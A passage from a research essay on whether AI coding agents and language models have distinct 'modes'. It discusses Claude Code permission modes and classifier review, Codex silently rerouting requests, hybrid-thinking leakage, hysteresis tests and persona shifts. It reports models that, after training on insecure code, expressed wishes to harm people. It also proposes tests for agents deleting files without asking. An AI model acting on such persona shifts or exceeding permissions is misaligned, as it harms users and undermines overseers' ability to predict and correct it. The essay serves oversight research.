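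The boundary can also move during a session. If a user types "don't push", meaning that the agent must not send its changes to a shared repository, the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes. The classifier rereads the conversation at every check, but Claude Code does not store the instruction as a rule, so it can disappear when the harness compacts a long conversation to save space. Forbidden pushes may then go through, even though the user has given no new command and the session is still in auto mode. Anthropic advises users who need a hard guarantee to add a deny rule, which the harness applies in every mode.

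Another mode change follows a definite rule. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. Users can easily notice this indirect transition because the harness asks them a question. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent carries on.

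Claude Code also has at least one shortcut that could cause the kind of mode error Norman described. Pressing Shift+Tab while the agent is planning leaves plan mode. Once the agent has presented its plan for approval, the same keys approve the plan, and the agent starts editing. A user who wants to leave without approving has to press Escape first.

The permission modes come close to the classical account. Anthropic designed and named all six, most transitions follow written rules, and the status bar shows which mode is active. They fall short of the account when a model's judgement, or whether a sentence has been preserved, determines what the harness allows.

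### The protocol drops its modes

The Agent Client Protocol is replacing its dedicated mode messages with a general list of settings that an agent offers and an editor displays, as described on its *Session Config Options* page. The mode becomes one of these settings, along with the choice of model and the level of reasoning.

The Agent Client Protocol (2026) added these options to its stable version on 4 February. On 28 May, the developer known as benbrandt, who drafted version 2 of the protocol, recorded the decision to remove session modes from it. The protocol's team published the first draft of version 2 on 20 July, and in early December the migration guide still described it as a preview that could change. Version 1 still has session modes, and according to the guide, agents and editors that support only version 1 are likely to remain common for some time.

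An agent can still offer planning modes, for example by listing "ask", "architect" and "code" as the values of a setting with the category "mode". The category only helps editors choose icons, shortcuts and placement, and programs must work correctly without it. In the protocol, a mode is therefore the same kind of setting as a choice of model.

The change suits agents because their configuration has several parts. An agent with three modes, four models and five levels of reasoning has 60 possible configurations, more than twice the number of modes on an airliner, although each menu is short. The parts also interact. Switching models may change which levels of reasoning are available, so the agent has to report the complete configuration after every change. The agent can also change the configuration itself, for example by falling back to another model after an error, and it then sends the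 editor the updated list. An editor could show all of this accurately, but a person might still lose track of it.

### A switch inside the model

A harness cannot enforce a setting for how a model reasons by withholding a tool, because reasoning consists of tokens, just as answers do. A hybrid thinking model can produce a long chain of reasoning in a separate block before it answers, or leave the block empty and answer directly. A marker in the prompt selects which it does. Developers teach the model what the markers mean by training it on examples of both.

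Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested whether the marker separates the two. They gave problems from MATH500 (mathematics), AIME24 (a difficult mathematics competition) and GPQA (graduate-level science) to Alibaba's hybrid model Qwen3-8B and, for comparison, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an earlier model without a thinking mode. Across all the answers, they counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which are typical of a model reconsidering its work.

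| Benchmark | Model and setting | Correct | Average length in tokens | Reflection words in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5 | 59.9% | 703 | 0 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3, thinking off | 82.9% | 958 | 646 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3, thinking on | 92.8% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| AIME24 | Qwen2.5 | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
| AIME24 | Qwen3, thinking off | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| AIME24 | Qwen3, thinking on | 63.3% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
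| GPQA | Qwen2.5 | 30.2% | 775 | 0 |
| GPQA | Qwen3, thinking off | 47.9% | 1,365 | 616 |
| GPQA | Qwen3, thinking on | 59.1% | 7,451 | 66,152 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the separation is only partial, because reasoning leaks into answers when thinking is off. The table still supports the view that the two modes are distinct in behaviour, since turning thinking off removes over 98 percent of the reflection words on every benchmark and shortens the answers by at least 64 percent.

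The comparison with Qwen2.5 is also weak, because Qwen3 is a newer model that might write longer answers for other reasons. As a further check, Wang and colleagues used another model, GPT-OSS-20B, to classify answers from three sizes of Qwen3. With thinking off, it labeled 92 to 100 percent of the answers as containing reasoning in their visible text. However, the sample problem in the paper begins by asking the model to "reason step by step", so a model that shows its working is following the prompt. The published check does not include Qwen2.5, whose answers might have received the same label.

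A better test starts from one model and varies only the training. Wang and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base, one on examples with thinking, one on examples without it, and one on a mixture. On MATH500, the copy trained only on examples without thinking averaged 430 tokens and used no reflection words. With thinking off, the mixed copy averaged 2,971 tokens and used 64,622 reflection words in total, more than half as many as with thinking on, so the switch barely worked. On AIME24, however, the mixed copy averaged 854 tokens with thinking off and used one reflection word in total. The strength of a trained mode can therefore depend heavily on the task, and in this case less thinking leaked into the non-thinking mode on the harder benchmark.

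The switch worked better with more training examples, with a somewhat larger share of non-thinking examples, and when the thinking and non-thinking examples answered different questions. It also worked better when the model learned to reason before it learned the two settings. With 20,000 examples, this two-stage order cut the average length on MATH500 with thinking off from 2,214 tokens to 870. The final recipe combined two stages with 140,000 examples. Compared with ordinary mixed training on 80,000 examples, it reduced the average length from 1,086 tokens to 586 and the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522, with accuracy unchanged at about 63 percent.

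The same recipe did not preserve accuracy on every test. On MMLU-STEM, which tests science and mathematics knowledge, it cut reflection words from 24,653 to 4,017, but accuracy with thinking off fell from 81 percent to 61. Much of the leaked reasoning had apparently been useful, so developers might disagree about whether the leak is a fault, depending on whether they want direct answers or correct ones.

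### Separate parts for separate modes

The same group later tried to build the separation into the model itself. A language model is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives every layer two feed-forward parts, one for each setting. The last marker in the input determines which set of feed-forward parts the model uses for the entire answer. The two settings share the rest of the model.

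The fair comparison is between the split model and a model trained from the same starting point with the 2025 recipe. When both started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and ran with thinking off, the model trained with the older recipe averaged 6.01 reflection words per answer on AIME24, and the split model averaged 0.35. The split model's answers were also shorter, averaging 4,101 tokens instead of 8,665, and its accuracy was 45 percent instead of 35 percent. With thinking on, the two models were about equally accurate.

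Even so, some reflection words leaked into the direct setting. The model did not learn them from the training examples for that setting, which contained none. The amount of leakage depended on the model's earlier training. When built from Qwen2.5, which had little tendency toward long reasoning, the split model averaged only 0.02 reflection words on AIME24. Wang and colleagues suspect that tendencies from earlier training survive in the shared attention parts.

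The result also depends on whether one measures reflection words or answer length. With thinking off, the standard hybrid version of Qwen3-4B used 0.17 reflection words per answer on AIME24, fewer than the split model, but its answers averaged 12,506 tokens, much longer than the split model's. On GPQA, the split model built from Qwen2.5 used no reflection words, but its answers were longer than those of the model it was compared with, at 3,857 tokens against 2,910.

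Thinking settings therefore meet most of the classical assumptions. There are two of them, developers designed both, and a harness can display which marker is in the prompt. In the split model, the setting also fixes the route through the weights. But choosing a setting does not guarantee that the model behaves as the mode's name implies.

### From switches to dials

Many models now have a graded setting instead of a switch. Wang and colleagues trace hybrid thinking to Google's Gemini, which popularised it with an adjustable budget for how much the model reasons before answering. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models offer several levels of reasoning. In Codex, the source code change *Add collaboration modes test prompts (#9443)* defines a mode as a combination of a model, a level of reasoning effort and instructions. It replaces an earlier planning preset that had the effort set to medium.

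Effort levels have names, as modes do, but they form a scale. Version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol has a rule that agents should list them from lowest to highest, which would make no sense for "ask", "architect" and "code". Someone who turns up the effort expects more of the same activity, such as longer reasoning and more checking, not a change in what commands mean. Effort levels therefore resemble the gradual agent of the previous section, whose behaviour shifted in small steps with no natural dividing point.

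Misreading an effort level is likely to do less harm than misreading a mode. A supervisor who mistakes medium effort for high will probably get a somewhat hastier answer, but one who mistakes an editing mode for a planning mode may lose files. However, users can't tell from the label "high" how many tokens the model will use on a task, and the same label can have a different effect on another model.

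### When another model takes over

Replacing an agent's model in the middle of a job is the largest change that can be made to its configuration. The conversation continues, but different weights produce the next token. If software makes this change without a command from the user, it is an indirect transition. In early 2026, some Codex users had their model switched this way without being told.

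When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex that February, it restricted high-risk cybersecurity uses to vetted professionals because it considered the model a greater cybersecurity risk than earlier ones (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also used classifiers to detect suspicious activity in conversations and sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity.

On 12 February, a paying user reported in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, that Codex had worked normally since the morning, then suddenly became much slower and "got very different feeling". The user turned on detailed logs, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had produced the response. This is one person's account, and the log does not show why the model changed. But a post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company as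 planning to add notifications "to make users aware that they are being rerouted". This confirms both the practice and the lack of notices throughout Codex at the time.

The software blogger Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that by April, Codex had begun to show a notice when it rerouted a request, and that the response logs included the model's name. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI could reroute all its requests until the user completed verification or the restriction ended. Vaughan also describes dozens of reports of ordinary development work setting off the classifier.

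The Hacker News user discovered the change as pilots often do, by noticing that the machine was behaving oddly. A notice solves that part of the problem, since the software already has the exact name of the model. But users still can't predict the next change, because they can't see the classifier's threshold. If OpenAI revokes access for developers who connect their own programs to GPT-5.3-Codex, their requests fail with an error code. The error interrupts their work, but they can't mistake it for an answer from the original model.

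### Which of these are modes in the full sense?

Whether a setting is a mode in the classical sense depends on how much of the agent's behaviour follows from its value.

| Setting | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked tools or sandbox | Which actions are possible | Which of the possible actions the agent takes |
| Classifier review | That a second model checks risky actions | Where the line falls in a new case |
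| Instruction to plan only | What text is in the context | Whether the model complies |
| Thinking on or off | Which marker is in the prompt | How much reasoning ends up in the answer |
| Effort level | A position on a scale | How much reasoning a particular task gets |
| Choice of model | Which weights produce the next token | Nearly everything the model then does |

Enforced permission settings are modes in the full sense, but they are modes of the harness. If an agent can only read files, its supervisor can be fairly confident that it won't delete a folder, but can't tell from the mode alone whether it will read the right files or describe them accurately. The choice of model is also an exact state with a name that software can display. The supervisor can predict less about behaviour from it than from a permission setting, because no document lists everything that GPT-5.2 does differently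 from GPT-5.3-Codex.

Thinking settings are real modes, but behaviour from one setting can appear in another, and how much this happens has to be measured for each model and kind of task. Effort levels are better understood as points on a scale. Instructed modes have a designer, a name, and often a clear rule for entering and leaving, so on paper they satisfy every classical assumption. However, the mode on display may not match the model's behaviour. An A320's control software acts on the same value that the crew sees. In an instructed plan mode, the display shows a value stored in the harness, while the model receives a sentence asking it not to edit anything.

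## When the context changes little by little, does behaviour drift or jump?

An agent's context grows a little each time it reads a file or gets an error message. Its behaviour may change a little each time too, and so drift over a long job without crossing a boundary. Or it may stay much the same for a long time and then change abruptly. Abrupt changes between stable patterns would give the agent something like modes even if no developer had built any, and a supervisor could try to learn where the boundaries are.

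### How a smooth control can produce a switch

Scott Kelso, who studies human movement, asked volunteers to wag both index fingers from side to side, either in parallel (both left, then both right) or in mirror image (towards each other, then apart). People can keep up either pattern at low speed. But if they start in parallel and gradually speed up, their fingers suddenly switch to the mirror pattern at a critical speed, and stay in it when they slow down again.

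Hermann Haken, Kelso and H. Bunz explained this in 1985 with an equation for the relative phase φ, which is 0 when the fingers mirror each other and π when they move in parallel. In its simplest form, it is

dφ/dt = −sin φ − 2k sin 2φ

where k gets smaller as the movement gets faster. At φ = π the right-hand side is zero, so fingers moving in parallel continue to do so unless something disturbs them. A small disturbance then grows at the rate 1 − 4k. When k is 1, the rate is −3 and the disturbance dies away quickly. When k is 0.3, the rate is only −0.2 and the disturbance lingers. Below 0.25 the rate is positive, and the slightest wobble grows until the fingers reach the mirror pattern. For the mirror pattern, the rate is −1 − 4k, which is negative at every speed, so nothing drives the fingers back when they slow down.

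Gaits work in a similar way. On a treadmill, humans and some four-legged animals change gait at one speed when the belt is speeding up and at another when it is slowing down, according to *Adaptive Control Strategies for Interlimb Coordination in Legged Robots*. Between those two speeds, they keep the gait they were already using. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

### Telling a switch from a steep slope

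A system can appear to change suddenly without having two regimes. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), writing about ecosystems, distinguish systems that respond smoothly to changing conditions, systems that change profoundly near a critical level, and systems that have more than one stable state over a range of conditions. Only the third kind shows hysteresis, but as long as conditions move in one direction, it can look just like the second.

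Grindrod (2026), in *Resilience, Tipping Points, and Hysteresis*, makes the same point with a seesaw, which tips suddenly when someone adds weight to one end but tips straight back when they take it off. He also recounts how catastrophe theory, the mathematics of such jumps, fell into disrepute after enthusiasts in the 1970s applied it to everything from stock-market crashes to revolutions, often by loose analogy and without measurable variables. People who write about the "phases" of a language model could make the same mistake, so it helps to specify which measurements would count as evidence of a phase.

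*Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model* (2009) lists some standard signs, called catastrophe flags: behaviour with more than one peak, sudden jumps, hysteresis and unusually large variance. Slow recovery near the threshold, as in the finger equation, is another.

Two-peaked behaviour is the easiest to look for. Suppose that, in some context, an agent deletes files without asking first in about half of cases. A tester could start 200 runs from that context, give the agent 20 opportunities to delete a file in each run, and count the deletions per run. If every decision is a separate coin toss, nearly all the runs will contain between 5 and 15 deletions. If the agent settles into one of two ways of working in each run, many runs will contain almost none and many will contain almost 20, with few in between. The average is the same in both cases. A single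 yes-or-no decision per run would not work for this test, because it has only two possible outcomes either way.

Testing for hysteresis takes more care. By Grindrod's definition, a system shows hysteresis if it has several stable states over some range of a control and the state it ends up in depends on the direction in which the control moved, even when the control moves very slowly. A tester could give an agent a series of similar jobs, each with its urgency stated on a scale from 1 to 10. The tester would raise the number step by step, then lower it the same way, and compare how often the agent deletes files at 5 on the way up and on the way down. The agent needs several jobs at each step, because otherwise a difference might only mean that its behaviour lags behind the number.

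Any hysteresis in a language-model agent must come from something outside the model, because a model with fixed weights gives the same probabilities for two identical contexts, however they came about. If the harness wiped the conversation after each job, there could be no hysteresis. If the harness keeps the conversation, the context still contains the request with urgency 10 on the way down, and that alone could explain the hysteresis. To rule this out, the tester could repeat the sweep with the same requests but replace the agent's own replies with neutral ones. If the gap between the way up and the way down disappears, it was caused by the agent's own earlier behaviour.

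To test for slow recovery, the tester would interrupt the agent with a message that pushes it towards the other behaviour, count the steps it takes to return, and repeat this closer and closer to the suspected threshold. A recovery time that keeps growing would fit a switch, but it would be weak evidence because recovery also slows down near smooth, reversible transitions, as *Predicting catastrophic shifts* (2015) points out. Conversely, *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews systems that shift suddenly without slowing down first.

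Missing hysteresis doesn't prove that there is only one regime either. According to *Cusps and butterflies*, a paper on marine ecosystems, noise can remove hysteresis, and an agent whose software picks tokens at random is a noisy system. Water and steam are distinct states, yet water normally boils at the same temperature at which steam condenses. Heating the liquid past that point without boiling it takes a careful experiment. Two peaks and hysteresis together would therefore be strong evidence for distinct regimes, but finding neither would leave the question open.

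### How many examples change a model's answers?

The most detailed measurements of a gradual change in context come from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed a model a statement and asked whether it was something the model would say. Before this question, the context contained up to 128 others, already answered in the role of a persona such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. They then measured the probability that the model gave to the persona's answer. That answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model could not match the persona just by agreeing more often.

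They also steered the model by adding a direction to its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the context. To find the direction, they averaged the activations for a set of prompts with answers that fitted the persona, did the same for a contrasting set, and subtracted the second average from the first. They could then vary how much of this direction they added, or add a negative amount to push the model away from the persona.

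Their explanation treats the model as weighing two hypotheses, that the persona is the right one to present and that it is not. The odds of the persona are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. In Bayesian reasoning, the log odds after seeing some evidence equal the log odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence. If every example counted equally, that term would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier research had found that each further example counts for less, so Bigelow and colleagues let the term grow as N to a power below one. Steering adds a constant amount that does not depend on the examples. The result is

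log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering and a is its effect per unit. The number b is the starting log odds, which is negative for a persona that the model would not normally present. γ sets how much the examples count, and α how quickly their value declines. The probability of the persona's answer is the sigmoid of the log odds L, which is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). This S-shaped function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The persona's answer becomes the likelier one at the crossover, where the log odds are zero:

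N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

As an invented example, let b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log odds are then −6 plus the square root of N.

| Examples | Log odds, no steering | Probability | Log odds, steering worth +1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | −5 | 0.007 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 25 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | +1 | 0.73 |
| 64 | +2 | 0.88 | +3 | 0.95 |
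| 100 | +4 | 0.98 | +5 | 0.99 |

The crossover is at 36 examples. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds moves it to 25, because the examples then have to add only 5 instead of 6.

For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to 725 averages, one for each pairing of 29 steering strengths with 25 numbers of examples. To test the fit, they repeatedly left out the results for a few neighbouring steering strengths and predicted them. The average correlation between predicted and measured probabilities over five personas was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

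Those figures slightly overstate how well the formula predicts, since many of the 725 points lie on a long plateau near 1, which is easy to predict. The crossover is harder to predict, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The formula also worked well (0.96) on a different task, where the model had to learn from examples to label financial sentences with the wrong sentiment.

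### Fast change without a jump

In the worked example, the log odds climb smoothly as examples are added, even at the crossover at 36 examples. The sigmoid turns the same rise in log odds into a larger change in probability near the crossover. Going from no examples to 16 raises the log odds by 4 and takes the probability from 0.002 to 0.12. Going from 16 to 64 also raises the log odds by 4, but takes the probability from 0.12 to 0.88. The formula therefore supports a more modest reading than that of Bigelow and colleagues, who describe the two sides of the crossover as distinct phases and warn that a model's behaviour might change suddenly once the context passes some threshold.

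With these values, the curve rises gradually, and no single example adds more than about 0.02 to the probability. Under the tolerance of 0.05 used earlier for the invented deletion rates, every context matches its neighbours, so there is no natural place to divide them. The curve looks more sudden when the number of examples is plotted on a logarithmic scale, because the step from 32 to 64 examples then takes up the same space as the step from 1 to 2.

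Larger models may shift more with each example. Llama-3.1-70B, which Bigelow and colleagues also tested, began to match the personas after only a few examples. If γ is 6 instead of 1, the first example alone raises the probability from 0.002 to 0.5, and the second raises it to 0.92. A supervisor would reasonably call that a jump, although the same smooth formula produces it, with each example counting for more.

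A fitted crossover isn't evidence of hysteresis either, because the formula includes the number of examples and the steering strength but not the order in which they changed. The experiment could not have revealed hysteresis anyway, because Bigelow and colleagues sampled separate sets of examples for each measurement instead of raising and then lowering the number of examples in one conversation. Any curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 has to pass through 0.5, and a supervisor may care about a different point. With the first set of values, a supervisor who could not accept a 10 percent risk of the persona's answer would have to stop at 14 examples, well short of the crossover.

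Some abrupt changes in output are not changes of mode. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a search for sharp changes in a model's output as one number in the prompt varies. If the question is whether the number is larger than 42, a model that compares numbers correctly should change its answer at 42. When the prompt was only a number, the output of one family of models changed sharply between 2020 and 2021, apparently because of how the software splits numbers into tokens.

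### What an average can hide

Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over 100 different sets of examples, and they report that it fits the averages better than it fits the raw data. An average probability of 0.5 could mean that each set of 36 examples brings the model to about 0.5, or that half the sets bring it close to 0 and the other half close to 1.

An average can hide how people change between walking and running. In *Overground gait transitions are not sharp but involve gradually changing walk–run mixtures*, Baker, Long and Srinivasan (2025) asked 14 people to cover 800 or 2,400 metres on foot in a set time, with a stopwatch counting down. Across trials, the required average speed ranged from 1.92 to 2.98 metres per second. The share of time spent running rose gradually with the required speed and reached half at about 2.5 metres per second. That curve alone doesn't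 show whether each person drifted from walking to running or switched abruptly between them.

Most people who used both gaits switched between walking at one speed and running at a clearly higher one, and avoided the speeds in between. At three of the four required speeds, the typical trial contained just one change of gait. On a treadmill, where the belt fixes the speed at every moment, the change comes at a particular speed. The same people can therefore produce a smooth curve or a sharp one, depending on what the experimenter controls and averages.

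For the persona experiment, plotting the 100 separate probabilities at the crossover would show whether they form one peak or two. Each set of examples is a different context, so two peaks might mean only that some sets are more persuasive than others. Two peaks alone wouldn't show that the model can settle into either of two patterns in the same context.

The experiment has other limits. Apart from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the models are small, and all are well behind today's best. Most of the tests offered only two answers, which forces the curve to flatten at both ends. Very strong steering made the answers fall back to chance, and steering had no clear effect on another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. A one-word answer to a questionnaire is also very different from an agent's choice of action after forty rounds of tool use.

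### Repeating a claim is not adding evidence

According to the formula, the evidence term will eventually outweigh any starting log odds if there are enough examples. This may be true of many different examples that all support the same conclusion, but it fails for a single claim repeated many times. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave models a question followed by copies of a single assertion about the answer. Some answers flipped almost immediately, some flipped only after many copies, and some never flipped.

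Their proof explains why, for an idealised model with unlimited context. The attention parts of a model compute weighted averages over the tokens in the context. As the copies pile up, they dominate the average, until one more copy hardly changes it. The weights also vary with the distance between tokens, but these variations even out over many copies. The same argument applies to each layer in turn, so the state from which the model predicts its answer approaches a limit. Enough repetition will flip the answer if and only if this limit, which depends on the question, lies on the other side of the boundary between two answers.

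In the repetition experiment, the same kind of pressure flips one answer early, another late and a third not at all. This makes it harder to see the boundaries as the edges of a mode, because a change of mode alters several behaviours together. When an A320 enters idle open descent, for example, its engine power and its way of holding speed change at the same moment. A supervisor who had learned where one of the model's answers flips would know little about where the next one does.

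### Small changes of wording

In the experiments so far, the context changes only by gaining more text of the same kind. Real contexts also differ in wording, and models respond less smoothly to those differences. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the term "prompt hypersensitivity" for cases where tiny changes in wording lead a model to different outputs. The problem arose during work on a test of models' values, and the remedy was to ask each question in about a dozen related wordings and combine the answers.

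*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews many earlier findings that models' answers vary with the format of the prompt, irrelevant text, the position of the relevant information, and the choice and order of examples. The belief formula doesn't capture the effect of order, because it counts examples but ignores their sequence.

Text can change only by whole tokens, so changing one word may be a big step for the model. Researchers can take smaller steps by working with embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) describes experiments with points between the embeddings of "cats" and "dogs" that correspond to no real word. The models treated each point as an animal, and their answer to whether it meows depended on where the point lay between the two words.

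An agent's behaviour can change erratically with small changes in wording, which is different from both drift and a switch between regimes. If an agent asks before deleting, deletes without asking when one word is replaced by a synonym, and asks again with the next synonym, a supervisor has no stable regime to learn. Testers can average over wordings to smooth out this variation, but the average may hide a real switch. It is safer to repeat the runs for each wording separately and look at the spread before combining the results.

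Small additions also build up over a long session. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs and behaviour shifted a great deal in debates and under persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4 was more prone to gradual shifts as it read and did research. But the models' stated beliefs and their actions did not always shift together, whereas a single change of mode would more naturally have shifted both. A supervisor who monitored an agent by asking for its opinions could therefore miss a change in what it does.

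### Does an agent's own history hold it in place?

Developers can build hysteresis into an agent on purpose. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes an agent with a stored value for its emotional tone that carries over from one turn to the next. Hysteresis, measured as the area between the path down and the path back up, was zero without the stored value, 4.36 with a simple version, and 21.19 with a high-momentum version. Because the stored value is a designed state, a harness could display it like any other.

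In most agents, the closest thing to a stored state is memory, meaning notes that the harness keeps between sessions. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that called for careful, measured answers, then switched to one that favoured quick and decisive ones. After the agent had worked under the new description for a while and accumulated memories, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks, such as deciding whether to roll out a security patch with incomplete data. The average score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the new description and 5.4 after Tallam restored the original. The agent therefore kept 3.4 points of the 5-point shift, or 68 percent.

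Tallam calls this figure a hysteresis ratio, but it has a simpler explanation. While the agent was building up its memories, its users repeatedly expressed a preference for speed and confidence. The agent may just have been following those remembered preferences as instructions from another part of its context. Separating the two explanations would require an agent that met the same users and built up its memories under the original description, and none of the four conditions included one. The result also rests on only five tasks.

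Behaviour also seems to persist in ordinary conversations. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) put series of related questions to three open-weight models and recorded whether each answer contained a refusal, a factual error or flattery of the user's opinion. On one set of risky requests, the models refused 90 percent of the time after refusing the previous request and 33 percent of the time otherwise. The gap was smaller for factual errors on a trivia set, where the models erred 44 percent of the time after a previous error and 32 percent of the time otherwise. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely similar patterns.

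Simhi and colleagues arranged the questions so that each resembled the one before. Two similar requests in a row may both deserve a refusal, and then the answers would match even if the model had no access to the earlier exchange. The persistence faded when they shuffled the questions, but we would expect that whether it came from the model's earlier answers or from the similarity between neighbouring questions. A cleaner test would keep the questions the same and change only the model's earlier answers.

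In a related problem, models do worse when they receive the requirements of a task over several messages than when they receive them all at once. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) cites a simulation of more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, in which performance was 39 percent lower on average. This is a kind of path dependence, since the same information produced different results depending on how it arrived. An obvious possible cause is the model's own premature answers. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tested this by replacing the model's earlier replies with short neutral text, but the average effect was only +0.027 over 2,973 pairs of conversations. Individual replies differed in how much they mattered, so a few may still do serious damage.

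How long an influence lasts also depends on how much text the harness keeps. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted foreign text along the way. He grouped the results by similarity and checked whether the loop had left its original group and was still outside it at the end. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, 400 tokens of inserted text produced a lasting departure in about 36 percent of runs. When it kept everything, 400 tokens did so in about half of runs, and 1,500 tokens in 75 to 80 percent. Repeating one passage was less effective than combining different ones, as the results on repeated assertions would suggest.

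The loop looks more stable with the shorter memory because the harness has usually discarded the inserted text by the end. Kelso's volunteers, by contrast, returned to their pattern after a small disturbance because the pattern itself was stable. Chance also has a large effect on these loops. Even without inserted text, two runs from the same starting point ended in different groups about 35 percent of the time, so a tester who saw half the runs change course after an interruption could easily overestimate its effect.

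The best sign that an agent can sustain its own pattern of behaviour comes from a maze task. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that the quality of the first four steps in an agent's context strongly affected its next 60, even when the harness kept only the six most recent steps. The first four must have dropped out of the context early on, so they can't have influenced the later steps directly. Presumably the agent kept copying its recent steps, and the copies became examples for the steps that followed. A bad start might also have left the agent in a worse part of the maze, but a different way of clipping the context largely removed the effect, so position can't be the whole explanation. A supervisor who looked only at the latest instructions couldn't tell why one agent was exploring and another was going round in circles.

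## Are personas modes?

A persona is the character a model presents through a stable pattern of tone, values and choices. If a user asks a chatbot to answer as a pirate, its vocabulary changes, and its advice about customs duties may change too. A change of persona resembles a change of mode in that it can alter many behaviours together, whereas repeating a claim flipped a model's answers one at a time, each at its own point.

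Researchers describe personas in two ways. In one, a model selects a character from a large set, much as a pilot selects a mode. In the other, a persona is a position in a continuous space of traits, and a model can move any distance through it.

### A cast of characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the first view. In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict text of every kind. Representing what the speaker wants and believes helps the model predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, so it learns to simulate many characters. In post-training, developers then train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". On this view, post-training selects and refines one of the characters the model can already simulate, and users of the finished product mainly interact with that character.

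Marks and colleagues at Anthropic do not claim the idea is original. They name several earlier writers, including one known as janus, whose 2022 essay described language models as simulators. In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model might count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain that the simulator view treated characters as short-lived products of role-play. The newer view puts more emphasis on the Assistant as a lasting default character.

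The forum version of the essay, *the persona selection model*, states the idea in terms of probabilities. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over possible characters for the Assistant, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each training example then makes the characters who would have given that response more probable and the others less probable. The result is still a distribution, so chance and context both affect which character appears in a conversation.

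This would explain some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people, perhaps because malicious characters are more likely than others to sabotage a program. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, and said there were 38 US states. Another model learned to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, but when a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the murderous Terminator instead. This comes close to a change of mode, since one fact in the context was enough to replace one character with another.

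Explanations like these are easy to produce after the fact. In the comments on *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the theory could also have explained the result if training on insecure code had left the models harmless. One of the essay's authors replied that the training examples looked deliberately harmful, and that nobody could have explained the opposite result with the bird names. The reader disputed the first point but admitted that the bird-name result was harder to explain away. The theory would be more convincing if its supporters had published predictions of these results before the experiments.

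Selection also doesn't require a small number of distinct options. *R²A* (2026), a paper on giving agents personas, writes the probability of a behaviour y, in context x and with persona instructions p, as

π(y | x, p) = ∫ q(z | x, p) P(y | x, z) dz

Here z is the persona state that the model adopts, q is the probability of adopting it, and P is the probability of the behaviour given that state. If q puts nearly all its weight on a few separate values of z, the model has something like a few modes. If z varies smoothly, the same formula describes a model whose persona can lie anywhere in a continuous space. The formula describes only behaviour, so it doesn't imply that the model has separate parts for selecting a persona and acting it out.

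The characters also seem less separate than an aircraft's modes, where engineers would call it a fault if an adjustment to climb mode altered landing mode. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were trained further on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues report an effect in the other direction, from the Assistant to a user whose words the model was writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the Assistant likes and one it strongly dislikes, and had the model continue the message. The model wrote "heads", which meant the preferred task, 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across many variants of this test, the same model before post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

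### Traits as directions

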